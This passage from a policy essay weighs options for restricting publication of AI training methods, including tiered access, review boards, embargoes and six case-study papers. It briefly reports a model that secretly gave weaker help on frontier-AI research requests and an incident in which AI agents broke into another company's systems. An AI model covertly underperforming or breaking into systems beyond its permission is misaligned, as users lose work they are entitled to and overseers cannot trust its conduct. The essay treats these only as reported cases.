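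Shevlane doubts that withholding pieces of information can achieve as much. When Microsoft researchers released DialoGPT, a chatbot that often wrote offensive text, they left out the last piece of code it needed to write anything. Users could do nothing with the chatbot until they found substitute code online, and then they could do everything. Shevlane concludes that no amount of how-to information is enough for the good uses but too little for the bad ones. The developer also can't take information back, and readers can pass it on.

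He wrote mainly about trained models but suggested extending the same principles to the software that trains them. With the optimizer, this would mean that the biologist uploads her model and data to a training service, which trains the model with the secret optimizer and returns it without showing her the update rule.

She could still try to work out the rule. The simplest optimizers change each parameter by a fixed multiple of its *gradient*, which measures how the model's error responds to changes in that parameter. If she submitted a model with one parameter and got it back after one step, she could divide the change by the gradient to find the multiple. More complicated optimizers would take more attempts. The service should therefore refuse very short runs, return only the final model and limit how many runs each user gets.

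Architectures are harder to hide behind a service, because a user needs to know the architecture to run the model on her own computer. To hide it, the service would have to keep the trained model too and let her query it remotely. A hidden data filter could still be imitated, because a user who submits a million documents and sees which ones come back has a million examples to train a copy on.

Someone also has to pay for the chips, and a hospital may not let a researcher upload patients' data. Shevlane recognises that running an interface for structured access could be too much for many academic laboratories, and suggests a shared platform that would host models for many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which models. This would also partly answer the complaint that structured access gives AI companies too much power, since the companies would no longer choose the users.

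### Four levels of disclosure

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, sets out four levels at which safety researchers could release their work:

- L0: the code, data and evaluation methods are public.
- L1: the authors publish the work but remove dangerous details and record why.
- L2: vetted outsiders get the sensitive material under agreed terms.
- L3: the authors announce the restriction and the reason for it now, and release the material later.

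A committee decides on each restriction. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who did not take part in the study and at least one outside expert. The committee must record who could misuse the material, how likely and how harmful that would be, whether redaction or controlled access would help, which level it chose, and when someone will reconsider the decision. Its members sign a public log entry. If anyone challenges the restriction, a new committee reviews it, and at least half its members must not have taken part in the original decision.

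The levels are based on a comparison with drug companies, which publish their trial data but not how they make the drug. This approach suits a claim that an AI model is safe better than it suits an optimizer. Nobody can repeat an optimizer experiment without the update rule, even with the test scores, so the public has to rely on the vetted outsiders. Few outsiders seem to do this work now. In Navaie's pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break the result. The sample is tiny and one person classified all the papers, but I don't expect readers at level L2 to check much unless they are paid to.

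The public log would also need to change for algorithms. Each entry lists the kinds of material withheld, and a rival who read "optimizer update rule" would know where to look. The log could omit the kind of material until the restriction ends. A later review can only loosen a restriction on an algorithm, so a cautious committee should start with a short list of readers and add to it later.

### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

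The best-known attempt to give dangerous details only to approved readers failed before any of them received the details. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its to *Nature*.

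The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to read both papers. In December 2011 the government announced the board's advice to publish the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board had no power to stop publication, but the journals held the papers back while officials worked on a way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. Laboratories that tracked bird flu, for example, wanted to know which mutations to look for. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days.

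Officials never found a workable way to share the details:

- Nobody had settled who would hold them, who would decide which scientists qualified, or how to stop recipients from passing them on.
- A redacted paper might have lost its exemption from American export rules, so the authors might have needed a licence to send the missing pages abroad.
- Freedom-of-information law might have forced an American agency that held the details to release them.
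- Countries with outbreaks supply the virus samples that flu researchers need. Fouchier's virus came from an Indonesian sample, and Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it got too little in return. Withholding the results from such countries could have led them to withhold samples again.
- Fouchier had described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and other scientists had read drafts.

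In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them flu experts. They concluded that nobody could quickly set up a channel for giving the details only to vetted readers, and they favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. Fouchier's revision made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. Fouchier still had to get a Dutch export licence before he could send his revised paper to *Science*, and he applied for it under protest. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

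The new information probably changed some votes, but the board had also lost its preferred option, because there was no channel for giving the details only to vetted readers. It had to choose between publishing the details and withholding them from everyone, including the laboratories watching for the virus. An AI scheme would have the same problem if officials waited for the first dangerous paper before deciding who could read it.

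### Channels that biologists have built since

Biologists now have a way to share sensitive details only with vetted readers, which officials lacked in 2012. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the screening software used by companies that sell synthetic DNA often missed them. They tested this on computers, with more than 70,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, and worked with screening providers on a fix before publishing.

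They gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit in Geneva, which sorted the material into tiers by how dangerous it is. Applicants state their identity, employer and purpose, experts review the request, and approved readers sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy. Microsoft, where Wittmann and Horvitz work, paid into an endowment to keep the scheme running. The arrangement also provides for releasing material that stops being dangerous and for another organisation to take over if the nonprofit closes. An AI scheme could copy nearly all of this, but a reader could memorize an optimizer much more easily than this large set of sequences and code.

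Other biologists want to restrict the data that AI models learn from. *Biological Data Governance in an Age of AI*, a 2026 proposal in *Science*, would sort new biological data into five security levels. Most data would stay open, with the tightest controls on data that link a virus's genes to dangerous properties such as how easily it spreads. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA released in 2025, had already excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from its training data. Because they published the model's weights, other researchers could restore some of the missing ability by training it further on viral sequences from public databases. Controls on new data will last longer if no similar data are publicly available.

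### How many readers can keep a secret

Suppose each approved reader has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the optimizer in any year, and that the readers act independently. The chance that none of n readers leaks is 0.999^n, so

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.999^n.

With 100 readers the chance is about 10 percent a year, and with 1,000 it is 63 percent.

The leak rate adds to the rate at which a rival would find the method without a leak, just as the rates for the different routes to a substitute add together in Commey's model. The table assumes that any leak reaches the rival at once.

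| Approved readers | Chance of a leak within a year | Average wait, rival who would otherwise need 6 months | Average wait, rival who would otherwise need 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 6 months | 24 months |
| 100 | 10% | 5.7 months | 20 months |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4 months | 8 months |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 1 month | 1.1 months |

The methods most worth keeping secret are also the ones that the fewest people can be allowed to read. Admitting 1,000 readers shortens the delay before rivals have a method by only two months if they would rediscover it within six months anyway, but by two-thirds if it is hard to rediscover.

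The 0.1 percent is an assumption, and the assumption that copies leak independently matters just as much. Suppose instead that the 1,000 readers work at ten institutions, each institution keeps its copies on one server, and copies leak only when someone breaks into a server. If each copy still has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak falls from 63 percent to about 1 percent, because all the copies at an institution leak together.

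Shared risks can also make the formula's estimate far too low. If the holder's own website has a 5 percent yearly chance of being hacked, cutting the list from 100 readers to ten won't bring the total risk below 5 percent. A spy service will also pick the reader with the weakest security, whose risk may be much higher than 0.1 percent even if that figure is right for the average reader. A careful reader may also become careless once she learns that several colleagues have already talked. I would therefore use the formula to compare reader lists of different lengths, not to promise that a method is safe.

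### What outside evaluators may publish

A dispute in October 2026 concerned outside evaluators, vetted readers whose job is to tell the public about a company's risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have editorial independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

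Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. More than 200 researchers had signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings and be protected from retaliation.

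Two days after the story, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in a few categories such as customer data and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of three. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish without approval, while those in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move in at Anthropic") says Anthropic won't show METR its architectures because it fears leaks, since evaluators may also work for other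 companies, but will generally try to share them when there is a strong enough reason. The six can't show their work even to METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic did not redact METR's main conclusions about risk, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

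Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. The second reason is the usual one for withholding algorithms, and I find it plausible, but an outsider can't tell which reason explains any particular redaction.

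Anthropic shared the private version of its risk report with METR, which published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but also said the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. So a vetted reader can publicly question a company's judgement without revealing its methods, if the agreement allows it.

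Evaluators may still hold back if the company can decide not to invite them again. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Reuters, they stood by their findings but said that the risk of discouraging developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had affected their drafting and redaction decisions. For restricted algorithms, a body other than the company should therefore choose the readers who check a claim, and the agreement should let those readers say publicly if it is false.

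### Access that someone else can switch off

Scientists complained about this kind of dependence in June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The model had a safeguard that made it give less effective help, without telling the user, if it detected a request about developing frontier language models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called this "appalling" in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, according to a statement to Wired quoted by Willison (2026).

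In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert argued that the company should have had a programme from the start to give academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. The page also includes a complaint from someone in a neighbouring field, who builds language models of genomes and said they wouldn't even try to use Fable because of its filter.

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and a related model, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer (Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research*). It probably did this because it couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign. The researcher who wrote that account got access back about two weeks later, with a window of one week (Future of Being Human's *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and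 writing*). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive security research (Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026)).

These complaints concerned an AI model, but a biologist who trained her models through a restricted service could lose access the same way, halfway through an experiment. Unless she has broken the terms, the holder should have to give her notice and let her finish projects it has already approved.

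### Scientists cut off after 1914, and cheaper mice

Two studies by economists measure what happens when some scientists lose or gain access that others have. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger, uses the First World War and its aftermath. The war stopped most journals from crossing between the Allies and the Central Powers, and afterwards Allied scientists kept those from the Central Powers out of international conferences and associations until the mid-1920s.

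They used prewar citations to work out how much scientists in each field and country relied on the best recent research from home and how much on research from abroad. They then compared how the two groups' output changed after 1914. Scientists who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific words that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 percent of research, ranked by citations, as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent.

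Because the war disrupted science in many other ways, the study compared scientists with different reading habits instead of comparing output before and after 1914. The result is discouraging for tiered access, because a scheme that restricts only the most important methods restricts the ones whose loss seems to hurt most. But the scientists of 1914 lost access to whole countries' research, while a biologist under tiered access would lose only a few methods.

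*Of Mice and Academics* (2016), by Fiona Murray, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, studies a case in which academics gained easier access to genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two kinds, one prone to cancer and one in which scientists could switch off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. Academics who wanted the mice had to accept terms that limited sharing and gave DuPont claims on later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999, the NIH reached agreements with DuPont that let academics use and share the mice much more freely.

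The economists compared citations of the papers that introduced these mice with citations of papers on mice the agreements didn't cover. Research that built on DuPont's mice increased after the agreements. Much of the increase came from scientists who had not worked with the mice before, and the research went in more varied directions. Researchers did not create fewer new mice, even though weaker patent rights could have discouraged them.

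DuPont's terms resemble those a vetted reader would sign. Academics already knew that the mice existed and how they worked, yet the paperwork alone seems to have deterred many of them. Newcomers seeking access to a secret optimizer would face the paperwork without knowing exactly what they were applying for.

### Who would be left out

Small institutions would struggle to apply. A college with one computational biologist doesn't have a large university's lawyers to negotiate an agreement, staff to secure a server, or range of projects to spread the cost over. Gross found a similar pattern in wartime, when secrecy did the most harm to firms without research contracts. The holder could help by offering a standard, non-negotiable agreement and a training service that doesn't require users to have a secure server.

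Foreign researchers would often fail the vetting however good their work was. In April 2025 the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled databases of human genetic and health data. A scheme meant to slow Chinese AI companies would almost certainly exclude Chinese biologists too, because an American official can't easily check what a laboratory in Shanghai does with a formula. If China answered by restricting its own methods, American scientists would lose access to work like DeepSeek's.

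People in other disciplines are the hardest to help, because they may never apply. A statistician who reads that somebody has trained protein models cheaply has no reason to think the restricted methods would solve her own problem. The holder could employ a few scientists to read the methods and look for fields that could use them, but the scientists would have to guess, and the mouse study suggests that much of the benefit comes from people nobody had thought of.

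Keeping the list of vetted readers short enough to make a leak unlikely excludes nearly everyone. If the holder of the details admits 100 readers to keep the yearly chance of a leak near 10 percent, then even if all of them attend the leading AI conferences, they make up only about one in 700 attendees.

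## The options applied to six published papers

The blanket ban and the four narrower options are easiest to compare when applied to the same papers. The six papers below present an optimizer, a faster way to run transformers, a scaling study, a method for training models to reason, a way to train across distant machines, and a study of how language models work internally.

### What the papers contributed

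Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, corrected a flaw in Adam, a popular optimizer. Researchers often shrink every parameter slightly at each training step, which helps a model do well on data it hasn't seen. Common software did this by adding a penalty to the loss. Adam then scaled the penalty down for parameters with large gradients, so those parameters shrank too little. The corrected version, AdamW, shrinks them in a separate step:

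new parameter = old parameter − η × (Adam's step) − η × λ × (old parameter),

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the amount of shrinkage. In tests on small images, AdamW made about 15 percent fewer errors than Adam. Barnett puts the experiments at 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. Within about a year other groups had used AdamW to detect faces, to train the first GPT model, and to recognise error signals in recordings from inside the brain. Switching from Adam raised the accuracy of one brain-signal network from 61.3 to 72.0 percent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still gives a standard AdamW setting for language models.

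*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) speeds up the step in which a transformer compares every token in a passage with every other. Ordinary software writes the resulting table of scores to the chip's large, slow memory and reads it back. FlashAttention splits the work into blocks that fit in the chip's small, fast memory, so it never stores the whole table. In one test, the arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and the time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the typical speed-up at two to three times.

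Using less memory also let models read longer documents. Dao and colleagues tested this on hospital discharge summaries and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Raising the input limit from 512 tokens to about 8,000 improved the score on the legal cases from 72.2 to 80.7 out of 100. Part of the idea was already public, because Rabe and Staats (2021) had described a similar way to save memory five and a half months earlier in *Self-attention Does Not Need O(n^2) Memory*, though their method ran no faster than ordinary software.

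For the Chinchilla study, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of compute gives the best balance between N and D. The researchers tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It beat Gopher, which was four times larger and was trained with the same 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

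Barnett's figure for the study, 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, is smaller than that one run, so it must leave the run out. Including it brings the total to about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Kaplan's mistaken rule had stood for 26 months. Biologists have since worked out similar formulas for protein models, and *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains the approach. The study's rule now matters less to developers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it minimises loss only for a fixed training budget, and that many developers now train small models on far more text because these are cheaper to run.

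*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough settings to calculate an upper limit on the computation used to train R1-Zero from its base model. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The maximum length was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that, so the model wrote at most 211 billion tokens. At ten FLOP per active parameter per token, that comes to roughly 8 × 10^22 FLOP. The real figure is lower, because most answers were shorter than the maximum. Training the base model took another 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

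Scientists have used both the finished R1 model and its training method. *Bridging Technology and Humanities* (2025) evaluates R1 for research in the humanities and social sciences, an evaluation that requires only the model. FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory, used the same reinforcement learning algorithm in 2025 to train ether0, a model that reasons about chemistry.

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2023, reduces the need for fast connections between chips. Chips in a training run normally exchange updates after every step. With DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, using AdamW, before the sites combine their changes. Using eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A year later, the company Prime Intellect used the approach to train INTELLECT-1, a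 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Hospitals use an older, related method, federated averaging, to train models together without pooling patients' records, but DiLoCo has no well-known use outside general AI.

The last paper is safety research. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. When a name appears a second time in a passage, an induction head helps the model complete it. The researchers found that these heads form early in training, just as models become much better at using context. Neuroscientists have since compared the heads with models of human memory.

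About nine months later, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues designed an architecture called H3. They used small tests based on induction heads to find out what existing alternatives to the transformer couldn't do. Four of them had also worked on FlashAttention.

The next table shows how long a capable rival might have waited for each method if nobody had published it. The compute and evidence entries are on record or derived from recorded figures, but the waits in the last column are judgements.

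| Work | Experimental compute, FLOP | Evidence on rediscovery | Assumed average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.8 × 10^19 | Adam's flaw stood for almost three years | 24 months |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | Similar memory-saving method 5.5 months earlier | 6 months |
| Chinchilla | About 7 × 10^23 | Kaplan's rule stood for 26 months | 24 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Under 10^23, plus the base model | Moonshot reported similar results the same week | 1 month |
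| DiLoCo | Unknown | Federated averaging dates from 2016 | 12 months |
| Induction heads | Unknown | Anthropic had described them three months earlier | 12 months |

The two 24-month waits may be too long. A company can correct a mistake privately, and people look harder for mistakes once training becomes expensive.

### The exact rules

- *Blanket ban:* nobody may publish a method that improves general AI models or makes them cheaper to train.
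- *Embargo:* the ban applies to the same papers, but only for twelve months from the day of deposit.
- *Review:* authors must submit a paper if its results imply a compute-equivalent gain above 1.5 on general-purpose models, counting savings in chip time as well as in FLOP. The board has sixty days, and silence means that the authors may publish. It can hold a paper for up to twelve months from submission and does so whenever the gain is above 2.
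- *Recipe rule:* if a training run uses at least a hundredth of the computation of the largest published run, the developer withholds the data details, settings, hardware arrangement and findings about which methods worked. Computation used for the base model counts.
- *Tiered access:* the papers that the review board would hold go to 100 approved readers at once and to nobody else, with no end date. Each reader has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the method in a year.

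The recipe threshold moves over time. In March 2022 the largest run that Hoffmann and colleagues listed took about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 8.6 × 10^21. By January 2025, Llama 3 would have raised it to 3.8 × 10^23.

The results below use the expected-delay formula from the earlier analysis of embargoes. "No" means the rule would not restrict the paper's main finding. All the delays depend on the assumed waits, so they are judgements too.

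| Work | Blanket ban | Embargo | Review | Recipe rule | Tiered access | What adjacent science would lose if the method stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes, 24 months | Yes, 9 months | No | No | No | More accurate models of images and brain signals |
| FlashAttention | Yes, 6 months | Yes, 5 months | Yes, 5 months | No | Yes, 6 months | Cheaper training; models that read long medical and legal documents |
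| Chinchilla | Yes, 24 months | Yes, 9 months | Yes, 9 months | In part, about 1 month | Yes, 20 months | A way to plan protein models; outside checks of the formula |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, 1 month | Yes, 1 month | Yes, 1 month | In part, under 1 month | Yes, 1 month | A worked example for chemistry and other fields with checkable answers |
| DiLoCo | Yes, 12 months | Yes, 8 months | No | No | No | Probably little; some shared training by groups without large clusters |
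| Induction heads | No | No | No | No | No | Nothing, because every rule leaves the paper alone |

The ban produces the longest delays, but some matter more than others. Chinchilla's correction saved a large developer far more computation than AdamW did, and a rival could have gone two years without AdamW and lost little. If rivals had needed only six months to find AdamW on their own, the ban would have delayed them by six months and the embargo by five.

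None of the rules would have delayed a capable rival's use of R1's method by more than about a month, though university groups and small companies would have waited much longer.

Whether the review rule covers FlashAttention depends on how the rule measures savings. Because FlashAttention does more arithmetic than the method it replaces, a trigger that counted only FLOP would exempt it, even though it cuts training time by more than half. For R1, the board would need an outside estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models is equivalent to using ten times more pre-training computation.

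The recipe rule allows Hoffmann and colleagues to publish most of their study. Their fixed-budget experiments used at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP each, below the threshold, and one comparison at 10^21 FLOP already showed that their formula clearly outperformed Kaplan's rule. They would have to withhold only Chinchilla, the test that made the formula convincing. At the prices DeepSeek reported, a rival could repeat that run for about $1 million. For R1, DeepSeek would have to withhold details such as the *clip ratio*, which limits how far one update can move the model. DeepSeek found that too low a value hurts performance and too high a value can make training unstable.

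### A shared tool

AdamW is the hardest of the six to restrict without harming other sciences, because brain researchers and language-model companies use the same line of code.

A rule about papers would also have to cover software. Volunteers soon added AdamW to PyTorch, TensorFlow, Keras and Caffe, the main programming libraries for neural networks. Robin Schirrmeister, who helped with the PyTorch version, also co-wrote the brain-signal study. Under a ban, he could have used the optimizer in his laboratory only if someone had told him about it privately, and he couldn't have shared the code.

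The twelve-month embargo would have run until November 2018. OpenAI trained the first GPT with AdamW during that period, so the embargo would have affected the company whose work later mattered most. It probably wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from training the model, because OpenAI could have used ordinary Adam and accepted slightly worse results. The researchers studying brain signals could also have used Adam, but one of their networks would have been about 11 percentage points less accurate.

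### A safety paper with other uses

Olsson and colleagues proposed no new training method, so a ban on improvements to AI algorithms wouldn't have applied to their paper. The recipe rule might have covered the settings of their largest model, which had about 13 billion parameters, but a reader doesn't need those settings to understand induction heads.

Lawmakers could widen the ban to include research that explains how general models acquire their abilities. That would stop the induction-heads paper and probably most *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Safety researchers hope to use interpretability to detect dangerous behaviour, so the wider ban would hold back work that the ban's supporters want.

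Restricting the architecture makes more sense than restricting the finding, since H3's designers did claim to improve language models. But restricting H3 would also have had a drawback, because its successor, Hyena, led to HyenaDNA, which processes very long stretches of DNA, and to the architecture behind Evo 2. Biologists would have had to wait for these models or find another way to build them. An official in 2022 could not have foreseen any of this from a paper about how transformers copy names.

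### A method that weakens limits on computing

Other sciences seem to lose little if DiLoCo stays secret, but the narrow rules in the table don't apply to it because it saves communication, not computation. Barnett cites it as an example of research that could significantly challenge rules limiting large training runs.

Each machine in the INTELLECT-1 training run had eight H100 chips, half as many as the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored. But the whole run used 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so it would have needed advance approval under the treaty. Inspectors who looked only for large clusters could have missed every site.

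A rule can cover methods like DiLoCo only by naming them, as the draft treaty does. It could apply to any method that lets sites train a general-purpose model together over ordinary internet connections. But withholding such a method makes sense only if there is a cap on training runs to protect. Without one, a company with a large cluster has little need for DiLoCo, and secrecy mostly affects groups that want to pool small clusters.

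Even under a cap, twelve months of secrecy would have been a weak defence. The basic idea of training separately and combining the results was seven years old, and anyone trying to evade the cap would have had a strong reason to develop it further.

### Deciding without hindsight

The table assumes that the review board judges each paper's importance correctly. If it doesn't, the results for the ban, the embargo and the recipe rule stay the same, because they depend on a paper's subject or the size of a training run. The results for review and tiered access could change a lot.

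AdamW would have been very hard to pick out. Loshchilov and Hutter had tested it only on images and wrote that others needed to verify the results on a wider range of tasks. In 2018 ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, rejected an early version of their paper and gave a best-paper award to AMSGrad, another attempt to fix Adam. Developers now use AdamW far more than AMSGrad. Specialist reviewers had months to compare the two papers and preferred AMSGrad, so a security board with sixty days would probably have done no better.

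Suppose ten such repairs look equally promising and only one will matter. If the board holds all ten for a year, it delays a rival's use of the important one by about nine months but needlessly withholds the other nine. If it holds one at random, the average delay is under a month.

FlashAttention would have been easier to judge in May 2022. It gives the same results as ordinary attention, so the board wouldn't have had to consider whether the speed-up made the model worse. But the board would already have allowed publication of the Rabe and Staats paper, because a method that saves memory but not time has no compute-equivalent gain. A capable rival would therefore have had much of what it needed to develop FlashAttention before the board reviewed it.

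Chinchilla and R1 described methods that their developers had already tested on large models, so the papers included evidence that the methods were important. A board that reviews papers only after such a test has less to predict.

### A combined rule

That suggests a scheme built from parts of the narrower options. It would apply when a developer wants to publish evidence that a general method works in a run above the recipe threshold. The developer would deposit the paper and could publish it after thirty days unless a board objected. To object, the board would have to name the details that worry it and get a judge's order, which could delay those details by up to six more months. From the day of deposit, up to 100 vetted readers, including scientists from outside AI and people who will check the results, could read the whole paper.

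AdamW, FlashAttention and DiLoCo could still be published freely. If the largest model in the induction-heads paper crossed the threshold, publication would be delayed by at most thirty days. R1 would go to the board, which should release it after thirty days because Moonshot already had a similar method.

Only Chinchilla would be a good candidate for the full seven months. If a capable rival needed two years on average to find the correction, the scheme would delay that rival by about six months. Admitting the 100 readers shortens the delay by only about five days, because each has little time to leak anything. In return, statisticians could check the formula before most companies saw it. These vetted readers could have worked from the original data, whereas *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which came after publication, had to reconstruct part of it to challenge the original confidence intervals.

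Under the scheme, the board reads fewer papers than under the review rule and judges actual results instead of promised ones. The scheme does not restrict FlashAttention, so researchers working on medical and legal documents lose nothing. Unlike the recipe rule, it makes the withheld details public within seven months, and it limits how long tiered access excludes everyone else. It also avoids the embargo's automatic delay for papers that turn out to be harmless.

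This option still misses most new methods when they first appear. None of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue took as much as 10^24 FLOP to develop, which is roughly where the threshold would be today. Someone who thinks small published improvements are the main danger would gain very little from this option.

DeepMind could also have weakened the scheme by publishing the formula from its smaller models immediately and sending only the Chinchilla run to the board. Rivals would then have had to pay for their own test, which might have delayed them by about a month instead of six.

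The scheme, like an embargo or a recipe rule, doesn't restrain a company that publishes nothing. It would also give companies another reason not to publish, leaving fewer company papers for the outsiders who now depend on them.

DiLoCo needs a separate rule only in countries that cap training runs. Officials could name distributed training in that rule and require review however small the experiments are. But they would have to write the rule before the next such method appears, and that method may save something other than computation or communication, so the rule might not cover it.
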